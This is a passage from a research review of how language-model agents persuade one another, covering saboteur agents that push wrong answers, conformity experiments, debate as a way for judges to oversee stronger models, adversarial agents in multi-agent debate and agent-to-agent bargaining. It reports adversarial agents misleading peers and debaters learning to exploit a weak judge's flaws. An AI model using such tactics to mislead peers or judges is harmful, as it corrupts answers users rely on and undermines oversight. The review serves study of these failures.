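Ko and colleagues also varied the model that the saboteurs ran on. The listener was not told which model had written a response, so it could judge a peer's ability only from the text. With three saboteurs, a Qwen2.5 7B listener scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro when the saboteurs ran on the same 7B model and 22.6% when they ran on the 14B version. The drop was largest on the yes-or-no question of whether a request needs a tool, where a 14B listener scored 39.0% against 7B saboteurs and 8.8% against 14B ones.

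The 14B model's one-sentence reasons were about 40% longer than the 7B model's on clear scenes. But the difference was only about four words on the yes-or-no tool question, so length can't explain the largest effect.

Qwen2.5 14B was also a more effective saboteur on MMLU-Pro than GPT-4o, a generally stronger model. Ko and colleagues suggest that a listener gives more weight to peers from its own model family. But Gemma 3 12B, from another family, did about as much damage as Qwen2.5 14B to both Qwen listeners, which doesn't fit that explanation very well. GPT-4o may instead have argued less forcefully for answers it judged false.

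The stronger saboteur sometimes made a reasonable argument. In one example, a neighbour supports a transgender man who has recently received a mental health diagnosis, and the question is who doesn't have one. Four honest 7B peers gave the expected answer, the neighbour, but the listener agreed with one 14B saboteur that argued for "unknown". The benchmark counts this as wrong, but the scene doesn't include enough information to tell whether the neighbour also has a diagnosis. Some of the effect attributed to "perceived expertise" could therefore come from good arguments against a debatable answer key.

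### Logic, credibility and emotion

To test style, Ko and colleagues added an instruction for the saboteurs to rely on credibility (ethos), logic (logos) or emotion (pathos). They compared the listener's accuracy against these saboteurs with its accuracy against the same number of saboteurs given no style instruction. Their main results are for three saboteurs.

No style made the 7B listener easier to mislead, and its accuracy rose slightly on some BBQ scenes. The 14B listener was more sensitive to style, but the effect depended on the question. On MMLU-Pro, credibility and logic both lowered its accuracy in every group of subjects, and emotion was less effective. On BBQ, all three styles lowered its accuracy on ambiguous scenes, by up to 7 points, but had no effect on clear ones.

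Ko and colleagues infer that a more capable model is more sensitive to social persuasion, but two models from one family are weak evidence for that. A simpler explanation is that the 7B listener's performance had already fallen as far as a majority of three could lower it, although that wouldn't explain why the effect on the 14B model appeared in some types of scene but not others.

The comparison probably understates the effect of style, because the instructions for the "neutral" saboteurs already asked for reasons that were "logical and convincing" or "persuasive and authoritative". One set of instructions also allowed fake authority. The experiment therefore added logos and ethos to messages that already had some, and only pathos was really new.

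The paper's example of emotional persuasion also calls for caution. In a scene where a woman comforts a friend while a man stands awkwardly by, two saboteurs with emotional messages won the listener over against three honest peers. Emotional style made no difference on average for clear scenes like this one. The listener said it preferred the saboteurs' "more nuanced view of compassion", which sounds more like approval of an argument than a response to emotion.

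On exam questions, the result matches the tests with one persuader, where emotional appeals also did worse than logical ones.

### How much of this is social pressure?

Researchers often call it conformity when a model gives up a right answer after its peers give a wrong one. The term suggests that the model is influenced by the peers themselves, but most experiments vary the speakers and their answer at the same time. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two by keeping the wrong answer and deleting the speakers.

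They used 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets and six open-weight models. The models are small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each trial went as follows:

1. The model answers the question. The experimenters read the probability it gives to each option, and the most probable one counts as its answer.
2. They pick the wrong option that the model found most probable. This is the answer they will push.
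3. They add a block of text after the model's first answer. In the main condition it has six identical lines, "The answer is X", under a heading that says only that the text appeared before the final answer.
4. The model answers again. There is no random sampling, so any change comes from the added text.

Their measure is the harmful revision rate. Let $t$ be the correct answer, $a_0$ the model's first answer and $a_1$ its second:

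$$\text{HRR} = P(a_1 \neq t \mid a_0 = t)$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the rate covers only questions the model got right the first time. If the model gets 100 right and then misses 30 of those on the second try, the rate is 30%. A switch to any wrong option counts, including one that nobody suggested.

| What the model saw before answering again | Harmful revision rate |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
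| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully | 19.7% |
| Six lines asserting an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines asserting a wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named people who sound fairly sure | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The first three rows are controls. Asking again or adding text changes some answers, but far fewer than asserting a real option does. Rewording the six lines so that no two were alike gave almost the same rate, 65.9%.

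The group of six people appears to have made the wrong answer slightly less persuasive than it was with no speaker, although without that comparison its 57.4% would look like strong conformity. The expert panel added 12.9 points to the no-speaker result, but about four fifths of the rise from the simple re-check (10.3%) to the panel (79.4%) happened with no speaker. A claim about social pressure should rest on the difference that speakers make, which an experiment can't measure if it never removes them. The experiments by Ko and colleagues have this limitation because every response carried an agent's label.

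The average for "people" combines opposite effects. Numbered people raised the rate by 7 points in Gemma 2 9B and 9 points in Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it by 10 to 31 points in the other four models. So some models may respond to the presence of other people after all.

The control may not have fully removed the speaker. Prompts normally contain the user's words, so a chat model could take an unexplained "The answer is X" as a correction from the user. Hu and Qu use "speaker-free" to mean only that the text names nobody. When they tried other labels, the wrong answer flipped 80.4% of correct answers when it appeared as a retrieved reference and 67.7% when it appeared in a corrupted log, which does not read like a person talking. In a separate test on two models, calling the lines an "unrelated random string" cut the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%. The models gave more weight to text that looked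 like evidence, but text labelled as irrelevant still flipped about half of the correct answers.

When the six lines asserted the *correct* answer, models that had already answered correctly still switched to a wrong one in 25.7% of cases. Agreement can't have persuaded them to switch, so some of the 66.5% probably reflects small models getting confused by odd text rather than being persuaded by the wrong answer. The 75.4% rate in the check without answer options has a similar problem, because a plain request to re-check already gave about 49%.

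The 66.5% is not a reliable estimate for the leading models of 2026. Susceptibility rose with size among the three Qwen models, from 62.1% to 91.8%, but the largest had only 7 billion parameters. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the models with at least 27 billion parameters rarely followed even seven wrong peers. The control should still be useful for models of any size.

Asking a listener why it changed its mind is a poor substitute for such a control. When Hu and Qu asked models to justify a switch made with no speaker present, the models gave reasons related to the question in 95.0% of their explanations and mentioned having reconsidered in only 1.4%. This weakens Ko and colleagues' examples of each effect, which all rely on the listener's own account of its decision.

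### Longer arguments

Of these studies, Ko and colleagues' test of length comes closest to examining information overload. One saboteur wrote one, three or five sentences, or one or three paragraphs, while the four honest peers kept to one sentence. The shortest arguments averaged about 30 to 60 words and the longest about 120 to 290, depending on the model and the task.

| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B: one sentence | Qwen2.5 7B: three paragraphs | Qwen2.5 14B: one sentence | Qwen2.5 14B: three paragraphs |
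|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scenes, gender | 77.2% | 74.0% | 81.4% | 71.9% |
| Clear scenes, ethnicity | 85.8% | 82.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% |
| Ambiguous scenes, gender | 97.9% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Ambiguous scenes, ethnicity | 94.0% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 38.8% | 36.9% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Is a tool needed? | 57.8% | 56.9% | 56.0% | 53.5% |
| Which tool? | 73.8% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

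Accuracy fell in almost every row, but usually only slightly. On MMLU-Pro, the 14B listener answered ten fewer questions correctly out of 1,400 when the argument was longer, and the 7B listener answered 27 fewer. The only large effect was on clear scenes, where the 14B model's accuracy fell by about 10 points.

Ko and colleagues write that one long-winded peer can be as disruptive as a larger group. This was true for the 7B listener on clear scenes, where one saboteur writing three paragraphs did just as much harm as two writing a sentence each. But for the 14B listener, adding a second brief saboteur did more harm than adding the extra paragraphs (16 points against 9 on gender, and 18 against 10 on ethnicity).

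One possible reason the larger model suffers only on clear scenes is that it leans towards answering "unknown". Alone, it got 99% of the ambiguous gender scenes right, where "unknown" is the correct answer, but only 83% of the clear ones. The saboteurs always argued for the option listed after the correct one, so on clear scenes some of them must have argued for "unknown". In the example that Ko and colleagues give for length, a five-sentence argument that there was "not enough information" beat several one-sentence arguments for the right answer. A long argument for "unknown" could push this model towards an answer it already favours. Splitting the results by which wrong answer the saboteur defended would test this.

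### Length, facts, repetition and confusing detail

A three-paragraph argument has more words than a one-sentence argument and probably makes more distinct points, any of which could convince the listener. It may also repeat its conclusion, and its detail could overload the listener and hide a weak case. The experiments vary different combinations of these factors.

| Experiment | Length | Distinct facts | Repetition of one claim | Detail meant to confuse |
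|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer argument from one saboteur | varied | probably rose, not counted | may have risen | not tested |
| More saboteurs | rose on the wrong side | rose | rose | not tested |
| Meaningless padding | varied | fixed | fixed | not tested |
| Conclusion restated within a fixed length | fixed | fixed | varied | not tested |
| One to six identical lines | rose | fixed | varied | not tested |

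The padding and restatement experiments come from *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study that compared a persuader's reasoning with padding of the same length. The revision attributes much of the persuader's success to length and repetition. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues first varied the amount of padding. The listener adopted the wrong answer in 46.3% of cases with no padding, 47.0% with 20 blank filler tokens and 67.8% with 1,000. The filler contained no facts or claims, so length can matter even when it adds no information.

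They then fixed the total length at 362 tokens and varied how often the persuader's conclusion appeared among the filler. Filler of about that length without the conclusion gave 62.3%. Including the conclusion once raised this by about 11 points, to about 73%. Including it ten times gave between 72.6% and 74.1%, depending on where the repetitions were placed, so the extra nine added little or nothing.

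Hu and Qu found something similar with two of their models. A single line asserting the wrong answer flipped 91.6% of correct answers, while six identical lines flipped 74.7%. When each line came from a different named speaker, the rate rose from 51.3% with one speaker to 68.6% with three, then fell to 62.7% with six. They suggest that a single line acts as a concise cue, while many identical lines start to act as a disturbance.

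So in both studies the damage came from one additional assertion of the answer. The listeners gave it too much weight and gave little or none to later repetitions. If they had counted every repetition as fresh evidence, the double-counting error in Bayes' rule, they would have become steadily more likely to change their answers. This is some reassurance to anyone worried about an agent that keeps repeating itself, but the experiments put all the repetitions in one block of text, and repetition over several rounds of discussion could work differently.

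The padding result comes from only one persuader (Hunyuan-7B) and one listener (Qwen2.5-7B). Blank filler is also unlike anything an agent would write. It sits between the question and the point where the listener answers, so it may work by pushing the question further away. If so, a long message on any subject might have the same effect. The correct answer was also always option A and the wrong one always option D. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the order, the pattern across models held but the rates changed.

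A longer message is not always more persuasive. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, showed 11 models pictures with questions that all of them could answer, then sent one message in favour of a wrong answer. GPT-4o kept 26.4% of its right answers after a short, insistent assertion and 79.6% after a longer logical argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 62.3% and 90.7% respectively. Most of the weaker models kept fewer right answers after the argument than after the assertion. An argument about a picture has to make claims about it, such as that a bird's wings are folded, and more detail gives a model that sees well more chances to spot a false claim.

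As the last column of the table shows, no experiment here hid a decisive fact among true but irrelevant ones, as the data agent did when it listed 140 jobs without mentioning that half had finished. Ko and colleagues' test showed that a longer false argument can mislead somewhat more often, but its longest arguments averaged under 300 words, which a language model can read without difficulty. It is still unknown whether an agent can defeat another by flooding it with detail. Testing this would mean keeping the decisive fact constant while varying the amount of true detail around it.

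### People who receive more information

The best evidence that more information is more persuasive comes from human listeners. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and skilled people argue for British policy positions in live text chats. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while elite competitive debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Even after coaching, the debaters moved opinions 4.1 points less on a 100-point scale than the AI did. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the gap disappeared.

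The slower, briefer AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted opinion change better than the number of words did. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since true and false claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. Listeners were also poor at noticing which persuaders made things up.

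This could be overload, with people giving in because they can't check so much so fast. It could equally be ordinary persuasion by volume. Each claim may add a little, a larger number may make it likelier that one suits the listener, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish the last three explanations. The restriction also changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered.

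Two findings suggest that overload isn't the explanation, though neither is decisive. People who talked to the unrestricted AI felt that they had learned more and rated its arguments as stronger, whereas confused people might have said the opposite. Five to ten months later, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect. If people had agreed with the AI only because they had no time to think, its effect should have faded faster than the humans' did. But people can feel well informed by false claims, and nobody tested whether they could pick out the facts that mattered.

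The result also applies only partly to agents. A person has to read 294 words while the other side waits, and a quick reply leaves less time to think of objections. A language model receives the whole message at once, however long the sender took to write it.

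## Group debates: when persuasion raises accuracy and when it lowers it

In a group debate, every agent both persuades and listens, and may change its answer several times. Persuasion can spread a right answer through the group when the arguments are good, or a wrong one when they are bad.

### How a debate runs

Most experiments follow a procedure from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

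1. Each agent answers the question without seeing the others' answers.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasons, then answers again. The group repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, often three.
3. The majority answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

On six tests of reasoning and factual knowledge, these groups did better than a single model that reasoned step by step or reviewed its own work.

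In other debates, a judge picks the winner instead of the group voting. Each debater must defend an assigned answer throughout, even if it is wrong. Researchers study these debates because people may one day need to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and listening to two such systems argue might help.

### When better persuaders led judges to the truth

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and two copies of a model each defended one of them for three rounds. For comparison, a lone "consultant" defended one answer, which was right half the time.

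| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| A lone consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposing debaters | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the speakers more persuasive. A model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model, which had not read the story, picked the one most likely to convince the judge. The judge was right more often with more persuasive debaters and less often with more persuasive consultants. If a consultant always convinced the judge, the judge would be right 50% of the time, so the model judge's 54% was close to the lowest accuracy that persuasion alone could produce.

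Selecting for persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues conclude that telling the truth was easier than lying in these debates. But the set-up favoured the truth. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked exact matches, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those. They also kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so the story clearly supported one answer.

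If a lone speaker were always honest, the judge should believe it, and adding an opponent to defend the wrong answer could only lower accuracy. An opponent is useful because the judge doesn't know whether the speaker is honest. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found this pattern with GPT-4o and a small Qwen model as judges of claims about Covid and climate. A lone consultant raised the judges' accuracy when it was correct but lowered it sharply when it was wrong. Debate gave steadier results, although they still depended on the order of the speakers and the strength of the debaters.

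Later results for model judges are mixed. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), one agent gave the true answer to a question about a common misconception and another forcefully defended a false one, with no story to quote from. Even models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could write arguments that persuaded the judge to choose the false answer, and the judge was often very confident in its mistake. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weak judges, whereas *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a benefit only for people. In an experiment described in the latter paper, training debaters against a weaker model judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

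Debaters arguing for the true answer may have an advantage because they believe it, rather than because it is true. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the effect stated in its title. On questions that the debaters themselves get wrong, the one arguing for the false answer could then be more persuasive.

### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

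Du and colleagues compared a group with a single model, so their result doesn't show how much of the gain came from discussion. A vote among independent agents can also raise accuracy. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes a study by Choi and colleagues that found no significant difference in accuracy between debate and independent answers combined in the same way.

*Who Convinced Whom* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) also controlled for the extra thinking that a debate involves. In its "reflection" condition, three agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. The agents in each group were copies of one small open-weight model.

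| | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: debate compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points (may be chance) | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers: debate compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Groups that went from a 2–1 split to unanimity and kept the majority's answer | 76% | 73% | 83% |

Debate hardly improved accuracy, but it made groups more likely to be unanimous when they were wrong. Agents agree more after they talk, whether they are right or wrong, so a wrong answer is less likely to come with a dissenting vote that could warn the user.

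Batra and colleagues express this as a number of independent voters. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the three agents' correctness, the group is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

voters. On questions where the agents had first disagreed, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. The low figures follow almost automatically from the fact that 94–99% of the debating groups had become unanimous. They would be just as low if discussion had led every group that started out divided to the same answer for excellent reasons. They are a good argument against counting three agreeing agents as three witnesses, but they don't measure how much harm the discussion did.

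Debate transcripts may not show what persuaded an agent. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, before the agents had written any reasoning. In debate, 49–65% already chose their eventual new answer, compared with 13–35% in reflection. Many of the reasons in a debate transcript therefore seem to come after the decision.

In another test, a peer's reasoning moved Qwen about twice as far as the peer's answer alone did. To isolate the reasoning, the researchers removed only the final line that stated the answer. Reasoning usually makes its conclusion obvious, so Qwen probably still received an assertion along with the argument. The test therefore doesn't clearly show that argument matters more than assertion, which would contradict some of the experiments with one persuader.

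Debate should help most when the majority starts out wrong, because a vote would then produce the wrong answer. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) supports this, reporting that debate did better than a vote only when the misinformed agents were in the majority. When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than a vote, and it lowered accuracy on ethics questions by 7 to 12 points. A misinformed agent was no more convincing than any other agent that disagreed with its peers. It persuaded more agents because it disagreed more often and because of where it spoke in the debate.

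### Two groups with the same final accuracy

Persuasion corrects some of a group's wrong answers and turns some right ones wrong, and the group's final accuracy depends on both effects. Suppose two groups each answer 100 questions, and both have 60 right before the discussion.

| | Cautious group | Yielding group |
|---|---|---|
| Right before discussion | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 10 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
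| Right answers spoiled | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Right after discussion | 67 | 67 |

Both groups gain seven right answers, but the cautious group changes 13 answers from right to wrong or back, while the yielding group changes 49. The difference matters as soon as the questions change. If $a_0$ is accuracy before discussion, $c$ the share of wrong answers corrected and $s$ the share of right answers spoiled, accuracy afterwards is

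$$a_1 = a_0 + (1 - a_0)c - a_0 s$$

In a debate, the cautious group corrects $c = 25\%$ of its wrong answers and abandons $s = 5\%$ of its right ones, while the yielding group corrects $c = 70\%$ and abandons $s = 35\%$. Suppose these rates are the same for easy and hard questions. If both groups start with 80 of 100 answers right on easier questions, the cautious group finishes with 81 and the yielding group with 66. If both start with 40 right on harder questions, the cautious group finishes with 53 and the yielding group with 68. The yielding group finishes with about 67 right regardless of how many it had right at the start, because its answers depend mostly on what its members say to one another.

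Overall accuracy can change little in a debate even when incorrect agents often persuade correct ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small Qwen model reached 87.0% accuracy by debating, compared with 87.8% for a single agent. But when the agents started out divided, incorrect peers swayed the correct agent in 35–40% of cases. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) makes such changes easier to see by reporting final accuracy separately for groups of four agents that started with a wrong majority, an even split or a correct majority.

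### One agent arguing for a wrong answer

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, put an adversary into three-round debates among three agents. They gave the adversary a wrong answer, and it tried to convince the other two agents without ever changing its answer. The questions tested general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The researchers report that the adversary cut the group's accuracy by 10% to almost 40%.

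That figure compares groups with and without an adversary, so it includes a loss that has nothing to do with persuasion. Suppose honest agents are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. A majority of three honest agents is right 78% of the time. If one of them always votes for a wrong answer, both of the others have to be right, which happens only 49% of the time. The group has lost 29 points although nobody has changed their mind. (The loss would be smaller if the agents tended to make the same mistakes.)

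The change in accuracy between the first and last rounds is a better measure, because the adversary already has its vote in the first.

| Model | Misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |

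(All changes are in percentage points.)

In the four weaker models, agreement with the adversary rose as accuracy fell, as we would expect if the adversary was persuading its peers. In GPT-4o, agreement with the adversary fell on all four tests. The adversary apparently ran on the same model as its peers, so GPT-4o may resist bad arguments, or it may argue badly for answers it would otherwise reject. The second explanation is plausible because Ko and colleagues found that GPT-4o was a less effective saboteur than a smaller model on exam questions.

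Amayuelas and colleagues also used Khan and colleagues' method of generating several arguments and keeping the most persuasive. On the misconception questions, the change in accuracy was about 7 points worse with this method for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The method had helped judges find the truth when both sides used it, but here only the agent with the wrong answer used it, much like a lone consultant assigned a false answer.

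The obvious defences against an adversary were weak. Agents that had switched to the wrong answer didn't switch back, even in debates of up to nine rounds. Groups of up to six agents were more accurate overall, but their accuracy still fell by a similar amount during the discussion. Warning the agents about a possible adversary helped most models but not all of them.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *When collaboration fails*. One adversary using coherent, confident and misleading arguments lowered accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Extra agents, extra rounds and simple warnings were again unreliable defences. Letting the adversary look up documents made its arguments seem more credible, even when the documents were poor. In the 2024 experiments, added documents had slightly weakened GPT-3.5's attack, so this effect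 probably depends on the model.

### Puzzles with knights, knaves and spies

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied groups of honest agents solving logic puzzles. Each puzzle has four to nine characters: knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and spies, who may do either. The agents must work out each character's role from what the characters say about one another. They first propose a full solution, then debate one character at a time, revising their answers after each discussion, and finally vote on every character's role.

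After discussion, the share of four-character puzzles that groups solved completely rose from 17% to 69%. For eight-character puzzles, it rose from 3% to 36%.

Persuasion doesn't account for all of this improvement. Going through a puzzle character by character also helps an agent working alone, and the study had no condition like Batra and colleagues' reflection to measure how much. GPT-5, which was not one of the debaters, also broke ties in the final vote.

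The first votes were also unusually bad. On the four-character puzzles, individual agents solved 35% before the discussion, twice as many as their groups solved by first vote. Many groups mixed strong and weak models, so the weak ones could outvote the strong one. Discussion probably helped by spreading the best agent's solutions to the others, but a user who knew which agent was strongest could have asked it directly. Wu and colleagues found that the strongest member limited how well a group could do.

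Groups did better when they started with more correct roles and when they started without a clear majority. Showing agents one another's confidence, changing the order of discussion and going through the puzzle twice made no significant difference. Larger groups did better, but the researchers enlarged them by adding the strongest model, so the result doesn't show that size itself helps.

A wrong majority was the biggest obstacle to accuracy. Agents in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time, but agents facing a wrong majority ended up right in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and as few as 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These reversals were rare, but they contributed more to a group's final accuracy than any other kind of change.

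A model judge also rated the soundness of the agents' arguments. Agents that followed well-rated arguments ended up right over 90% of the time, while those that didn't were usually right less than 55% of the time. In a logic puzzle, though, a sound argument leads to the right answer almost by definition. The result shows that following good arguments helps, but not how an agent can recognise them.

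### Agreement about the Ship of Theseus

When a question has no right answer, agreement can look like successful persuasion even if the arguments had no effect. Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, simulated debates about the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same after its crew has replaced every part. The set-up, described in an earlier version by Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, had 140 agents running on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, each with an opinion on a seven-point scale. In each random pair, one agent argued for its opinion and the other could move its own by one point.

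When opinions started out evenly spread, the wording of the statement under discussion decided which side won. The population came to agree with the statement both when it was that the ship is still the same and when it was that the ship is completely different.

The earlier version attributed this partly to sycophancy, a tendency to agree too readily. The published version rejects that explanation because agents didn't accept every opinion equally. Speakers who favoured the statement persuaded them more easily. This describes Mistral well, since it resisted speakers who disagreed with the statement, but Llama accepted almost anyone's opinion at high rates.

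One scenario suggests that something other than persuasion also moved the agents. All 140 started out disagreeing with the statement, 101 of them strongly, so at first there was nobody to argue for it. The Mistral agents still drifted towards agreement, while the Llama agents continued to disagree. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, pairs of agents usually moved towards a fixed point that differed from topic to topic, mostly in the first round. Two agents that both drift towards the opinion their model is biased towards will come closer together even if neither has persuaded the other.

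Cau and Pansanella also conclude that fallacies, especially irrelevant reasons and appeals to credibility, help to change opinions. In the earlier version's evenly spread scenario, Llama agents changed their opinion after 72–75% of fallacious arguments and Mistral agents after 45–49%. But Cau and colleagues give no matching rate for arguments without fallacies, and Llama agents accepted most arguments of any kind, so the figures show that agents could be persuaded despite fallacies but don't establish that the fallacies helped.

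### Scoring the discussion apart from the answer

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, score how a group discusses separately from what it decides. They use four measures:

- Engagement is how far agents change their positions, weighted by how well they justify themselves.
- Responsiveness is how often agents move towards the rest of the group, with the same weighting.
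- Influence asymmetry is how far one agent dominates the others' changes. It is 0 if all agents have equal influence and 1 if a single agent has all of it.
- Balance is high if disagreement shrinks gradually, and low if it collapses in one round or keeps swinging back and forth.

For example, an agent that goes from −2 (strongly disagree) to +1 (agree) moves three points. If a model judge gives the agent's reasoning 0.5 out of 1, the move adds 1.5 to the engagement total, which the researchers then average over agents and rounds.

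People compared pairs of transcripts from debates about politics and city planning, which have no answer key, and chose the one with the better discussion. The average of the four measures matched their choice 70–75% of the time, compared with 56–63% for a model judge's overall score and 51–57% for whether the group had reached consensus. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

On 100 exam questions, the average score also correlated with getting the right answer (0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus). Among groups whose majority started out wrong, those with high scores recovered the right answer in 74% of cases, and those with low scores in 40%.

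These results call for caution, partly because 100 questions may have produced few wrong majorities. The scores also depend on a model judge's rating of the reasoning, and a judge that can identify the right answer may rate the arguments for it more highly. The scores would then partly measure correctness.

Another problem with responsiveness is that, on exam questions, an agent counts as responsive if it switches to an answer with more support among its peers. An agent can therefore raise its score by giving in to a wrong majority, if it explains itself well, but not by leaving that majority for a better answer. Pitre and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off or fell at very high values of several measures. The measures are useful for finding discussions that went badly, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

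### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported approach is to collect the agents' independent first answers and keep them. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, a vote on the first answers scored within about a point of debate, and it did at least as well as debate when one agent was misinformed. The first answers also show where the agents disagreed. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied panels of model judges in which an outside check, which ran the candidate answer, could replace one judge's vote. Before any debate, 16% of cases were close enough for one vote to matter. After one round, only two such cases remained, and the outside check changed no majority in 2,037 instances, so a check of this kind has to come before the discussion.

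Correcting a debate's result afterwards is harder. In an experiment described in the same work, a model read the whole debate and could overrule the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, and the model lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

Requiring evidence helps if somebody checks it. Khan and colleagues' judges could rely on quotations that a program had matched with the story. Without such a check, requiring evidence could reward agents for making it up, since Tan and colleagues found that evidence strengthened false claims about as much as true ones. An agent may also cite a peer's reasoning without having checked it. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated what was wrong with a plant. Grok changed its own verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate of the three, yet Qwen cited Grok's reasoning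 as the cause of 324 changes.

Little evidence supports recording each agent's confidence. Sharing it made no significant difference in the logic puzzles, and a dishonest agent can claim any level of confidence. A record of past accuracy looks more promising. Batra and colleagues described a peer as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. In all three models, the record affected the listener more than the title did, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. They didn't test whether providing these records makes groups more accurate, which it could do only if the records were true.

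A warning that protects one group of agents from misleading advice might fail in a similar group. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, a team leader worked with a misleading adviser, and the outcome depended heavily on the leader's prompt, the task, the number and order of the agents, and even their names.

In debates before a judge, adding an opposing speaker raised the model judge's accuracy from 54% to 76%. That opponent was as capable as the first speaker and could quote from the same text, which may not be true in a group that votes. If the group appoints an agent to oppose every majority, that agent will also have to argue against right answers. With members like those of the yielding group, it could cause more errors than it corrects.

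## Negotiation between agents: do appeals change the deal?

A negotiation ends in money or terms, so experimenters measure persuasion by what each side gets. No price is the correct answer, but most bargaining experiments give each agent a private limit, and the gap between the two limits is called the surplus. If a buyer can pay up to \$50 and the seller's cost is \$30, any price in between leaves both better off, and at \$45 the buyer gets a quarter of the \$20 surplus.

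Reaching a deal isn't always a success. When the buyer's limit is below the seller's cost, the agents should walk away. If one talks the other into a deal anyway, the persuaded agent has acted against its user's interests. An agent that looks after someone's money may also be right to refuse a stranger's emotional appeal.

The effect of wording is harder to isolate in negotiation than in question answering, because a bargaining message usually also contains an offer. If a seller lowers its price after reading "Please, \$35 is all I have", it may be responding to the plea or just to the number.

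### One agent asks another for money

In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) had fifteen agents play the Adversarial Resource Extraction Game. One agent, the requester, tries to get money from another, the holder. The holder's prompt gives it \$100 of lottery winnings. The holder can give away or invest the money if that seems reasonable, but its priority is to keep as much as possible. The requester's prompt tells it to raise money for people in need, using emotion, urgency or logic but no threats or deception. The prompt also lets the requester make up the people and their story, so the ban on deception is not very strict. Each agent writes up to ten messages, and a model judge records every sum the holder commits to giving.

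Every agent played every other agent in both roles, for a total of 1,049 games. Requesters got about 21% of the money on average, and holders kept more than half of it in 83% of games.

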